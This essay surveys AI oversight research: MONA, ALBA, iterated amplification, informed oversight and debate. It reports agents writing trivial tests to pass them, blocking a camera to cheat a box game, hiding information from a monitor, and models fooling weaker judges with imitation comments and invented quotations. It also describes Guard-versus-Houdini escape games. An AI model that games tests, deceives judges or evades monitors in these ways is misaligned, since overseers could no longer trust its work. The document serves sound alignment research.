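r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not appear in the second formula, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare a trick that would increase its later rewards. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

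This lets the agent do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if r_A equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, then an agent that maximises the sum perfectly does at least as well as the expert. Such an agent can improve on the expert's choice at every step.

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second, fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained the model ten times with each method. Gemini could already solve such problems well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer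 to leave room for improvement.

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's later score. The model trained this way learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored highly in training but badly on separate, reliable tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on the reliable tests, although nobody had told it that easy tests were a problem.

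The second experiment used a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A second box was therefore worth 100 steps, and a game lasted at most 50, so blocking the camera always raised the score when the agent could manage it.

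Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped. The researchers also trained three neural networks on the game with each method. Two of the three trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned the trick. MONA networks learned the intended behaviour, even when they started from a network that always cheated. This suggests that MONA removes the reason to keep using the trick, as well as keeping agents from discovering it. However, the approval came from a program that already knew the right way to play, so the game tests how an agent behaves when it has good approval but does not show how people could provide it. MONA also prevented the hack in a third environment, where a language model could hide information from a monitor.

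### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the right answer for each test. The researchers removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs, but they could do so only because they had noticed it. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, which is the problem Christiano described under soundness. Designers can shorten the steps so that each does less harm, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a system much more capable than people.

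MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking people could still usually detect and correct. They also do not claim that MONA guarantees safety, since an agent could stumble on a multi-step reward hack because each step happens to look good, or pursue goals that its rewards never encouraged.

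In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether an agent trained this way would learn to please its judges without being useful. Shah replied that he expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. If the agent were booking a table at a restaurant, for example, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link.

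Approval is safest when the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what it leads to. A more powerful predictor, such as a betting market, could judge more ambitious plans, but it might predict that a trick will succeed and so reward it. The overseer could also let the whole task play out and base the approval on the final reward, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tried an intermediate version in their third environment. They let a frozen model finish the task after each first step and used its result as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model, and the reward hacking returned.

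A practical system would have to learn its approval signal from data. In March 2026, Heath tried this in the box-pushing game (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*). Heath first checked the original result against DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple learned classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

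The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, while the agent with perfect approval did so 99.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, which an overseer could not provide without recognising the trick.

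## Training each overseer with the last: ALBA and iterated amplification

An approval-directed agent can only do work that its overseer can judge. In 2016, under the FLI grant, Christiano tried to raise this limit with ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization".

### How ALBA works

Call the overseers B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, and the agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on.

1. B₀ is a human. She rates a sample of decisions, and developers use her ratings to train A₀, a fast agent that is less capable than she is.
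2. The developers give A₀ more time, a memory, tools and copies of itself to consult. This makes B₁, which is much slower than A₀ but makes better decisions. Christiano calls this step amplification.
3. B₁ rates a sample of decisions, and the developers use its ratings to train A₁, which is fast again but more capable than A₀. This step is now usually called distillation.
4. The developers amplify A₁ into B₂, use B₂ to train A₂, and continue in the same way.

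The overseers can afford to be slow because, as in the counterfactual loop, they review only a small share of decisions.

The case for ALBA's safety is an argument by induction. "Aligned" here means roughly what Christiano later told Filan, that a system is trying to do what its users want, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. The argument needs two lemmas:

- Oversight lemma: if Bₙ is aligned and smarter than Aₙ, then training Aₙ to win Bₙ's approval produces an aligned agent.
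- Bootstrapping lemma: if Aₙ is aligned, then Bₙ₊₁ is also aligned, and it is smarter than Aₙ₊₁.

The human B₀ is aligned and smarter than A₀, so by the oversight lemma A₀ is aligned. By the bootstrapping lemma, B₁ is then aligned and smarter than A₁, so A₁ is aligned too. The same argument repeats for as many rounds as the developers like. Nobody has proved either lemma, and a failure in any round undermines every later one.

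In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) argued that the cost of such a scheme mattered because developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment if aligned systems were much more expensive than ordinary ones. Unaligned systems would then gain influence. His list of unsolved problems included versions of both lemmas.

Christiano also wrote ALBA as a program, with stand-ins for the AI capabilities it would need, to make the proposal precise. In his code repository, *alba*, he describes the system as theoretical and says it has "a number of deal-breaking problems".

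### When the agent knows something its overseer missed

Christiano thought the oversight lemma was the weakest part of the argument. An overseer can be smarter than an agent in general and still miss something the agent noticed about a particular decision. His example was an AI system meant to write an original story. It could copy an obscure story instead, and an overseer who had never read that story might rate the copy highly. Copying a story is easy, but ruling out plagiarism could mean searching everything ever published.

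This became known as the informed oversight problem. In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from its overseer, who really cares about some other quantity, U(y). Write E_A for an expectation based on what A knows. Training is safe if

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

for every output A could choose, since the output that A expects to score best is then also the one it expects to be best. The copied story breaks the equality. A knows that the story is copied and therefore worth little, but also that the overseer will probably rate it highly.

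One remedy is to show the overseer A's reasoning as well as its output. LessWrong's *Informed oversight* points out that the overseer would then have to understand how A thinks, which is hard to arrange for an arbitrary system. Christiano also suggested rewarding the agent for explaining its actions informatively. But Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, found that a good explanation sometimes makes the action look worse, so the agent gains reward for the explanation but loses it for the action. If the agent explained that it had copied the story, for example, it would lose the high rating.

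The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included informed oversight among the eight research areas in its 2016 agenda. For all eight, Taylor and colleagues (2016) considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system has failed to discover some fact or strategy. By this standard, an overseer who relies on the agent not knowing where to find obscure stories has not solved the problem.

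### How errors compound

Even if both lemmas hold approximately, small failures can grow from round to round. Suppose that A₀ makes one error in a million calls, that every overseer makes 100 calls to its agent for each evaluation, and that a single error spoils the evaluation. Suppose also that errors are independent and that each new agent inherits the error rate of the overseer that trained it. If eₙ is the error rate of Bₙ, then

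e₁ = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01%
e₂ = 1 − (1 − e₁)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%
e₃ = 1 − (1 − e₂)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An evaluation by the third overseer has as many chances to go wrong as a million calls to A₀, so it usually fails. Making A₀ a hundred times more reliable would allow only one more round.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If errors tend to occur together, they spoil fewer evaluations than this. If errors are independent, developers can remove most of them by asking three copies of the agent and taking the majority answer, which would reduce an error rate of 0.01% to about three in 100 million. But copies of one neural network are likely to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. An overseer could also check the answers it receives, so that one error no longer spoils the evaluation.

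It is also unclear whether a new agent would simply inherit its overseer's faults. Two studies looked at loops in which models learn from their predecessors' outputs, though neither builds on ALBA or uses a stronger overseer in each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that traits such as sycophancy mostly persisted or faded when each new model started afresh from the original. In a different kind of loop, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that models that initially refused harmful requests increasingly complied with them.

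### Iterated amplification

ALBA developed into a more general method, iterated amplification, in which a human stays involved in every round. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the method as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the human. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with many copies of the current agent, and Distil trains a faster agent to do what this team does.

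*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask copies of the agent which design is more useful, what each one costs and what could go wrong. The copies might delegate smaller questions to other copies, such as how many people use the current system. The person then combines the answers, which involves value judgements about costs and risks, and the next agent learns from the result. The division of labour doesn't need to be efficient, because the next agent still has something to learn even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

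### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a large team of limited agents would remain aligned. MIRI (2018) published his critique in May, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky's main point was that a system made of aligned parts can be misaligned. If good people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness doesn't affect what the whole computation does.

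He illustrated this with agents that each work for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a series of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were running a more intelligent program without understanding it. If they were, the program's alignment would be a separate question. A program that searched for whatever the agents approved of might learn to manipulate them.

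Christiano replied that he was not assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to build weak agents that avoid those kinds, combine them in ways that don't introduce them, and repeat. He agreed that if a team of aligned agents ran a harmful search, the method would be "back to square one". Whether a team can become more capable without such a search depends on how far people can break difficult thinking into pieces, a question he proposed to settle by experiment.

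They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky found the idea of exactly imitating a human exciting, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he thought only an extremely powerful AI system could produce one, and developers would need to align that system first. An imperfect copy might have hidden flaws, which he compared to those of a program requested to solve a Rubik's Cube. A test can easily show that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals.

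Christiano agreed that his method could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to catch hidden behaviour through informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer could see into the agent's thinking, and through separate work on finding the situations where an agent would behave worst. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. The method therefore still depended on solving the problem he had identified in ALBA two years earlier.

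Yudkowsky concluded that the method would not work unless one already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but thought other approaches to alignment would face them too. In 2018, he ran a contest for criticism, *Prize for probable problems*, and awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

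### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first experiments that October. They trained a neural network, X, on five puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One involved a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and asked where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. The overseer H could split the problem in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

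To apply the rule 32 times, H asked X for the result of 16 applications and then asked it to apply the rule 16 more times to that result. At first X answered at random, but H could look up a single application and answer the easiest questions without help. X learned those answers, which let H answer slightly harder questions, and so on. To avoid consulting H too often, the researchers trained a second network to imitate how H split questions and combined answers.

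The method solved all five puzzles and was at most modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. Errors did build up, because the team needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level down. This loss was far smaller than in the calculation above. In some of the puzzles, H checked X's answers and returned a question mark if they were inconsistent.

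Christiano and colleagues acknowledged what their experiments left out. H was a program they had written, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break up real problems, the central question in the dispute with Yudkowsky. The puzzles also gave X nothing worth concealing from H, so they did not test informed oversight. The experiments do show that a network can learn from a target that keeps changing as the network improves, without being given correct answers to most of the questions.

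### Book summaries and debate

In 2021 OpenAI applied a similar idea to summarising books, a task where people find it difficult to judge the results. It trained a language model to summarise short passages and then to summarise the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the whole book. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists this work and iterated amplification among the methods that depend on breaking a task into parts. It describes which tasks people can usefully divide in this way as an open question.

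Debate, which Christiano proposed in 2018 with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei, is more closely related to iterated amplification. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. In both methods, AI systems help a person with parts of a question. In iterated amplification, independent copies of the agent answer those parts, but in debate the answers come from a system trained to win the argument, so the judge relies on the opposing system to expose mistakes.

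### Chains of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They cite iterated amplification as one of several methods for letting weaker systems supervise stronger ones. In their version, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is harder than ALBA's plan, in which amplification is supposed to make each overseer smarter than the agent it trains.

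They had language models play four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If G and H are the two ratings in a game, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances of winning each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but gives the chain more chances to fail. More steps helped as the total gap grew in games that favoured the Guard, but a single step was usually best in games that favoured the Houdini.

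For a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They also produced the deceptive behaviour by instructing the models to deceive. The figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that a chain of overseers without amplification would be unreliable.

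### Training with debate

The strongest recent test covers one step of such a chain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They argue that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next in this way. Their method comes from debate, but they cite iterated amplification as a related proposal.

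When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model learned to fool it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge or an opposing critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the model largely kept this gain as training continued. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the checker.

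Debate also gave the model a new way to cheat. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones where no answer is clearly correct.

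The benefit may depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters for ALBA because the human judges only the first agent, and AI systems judge all the others.
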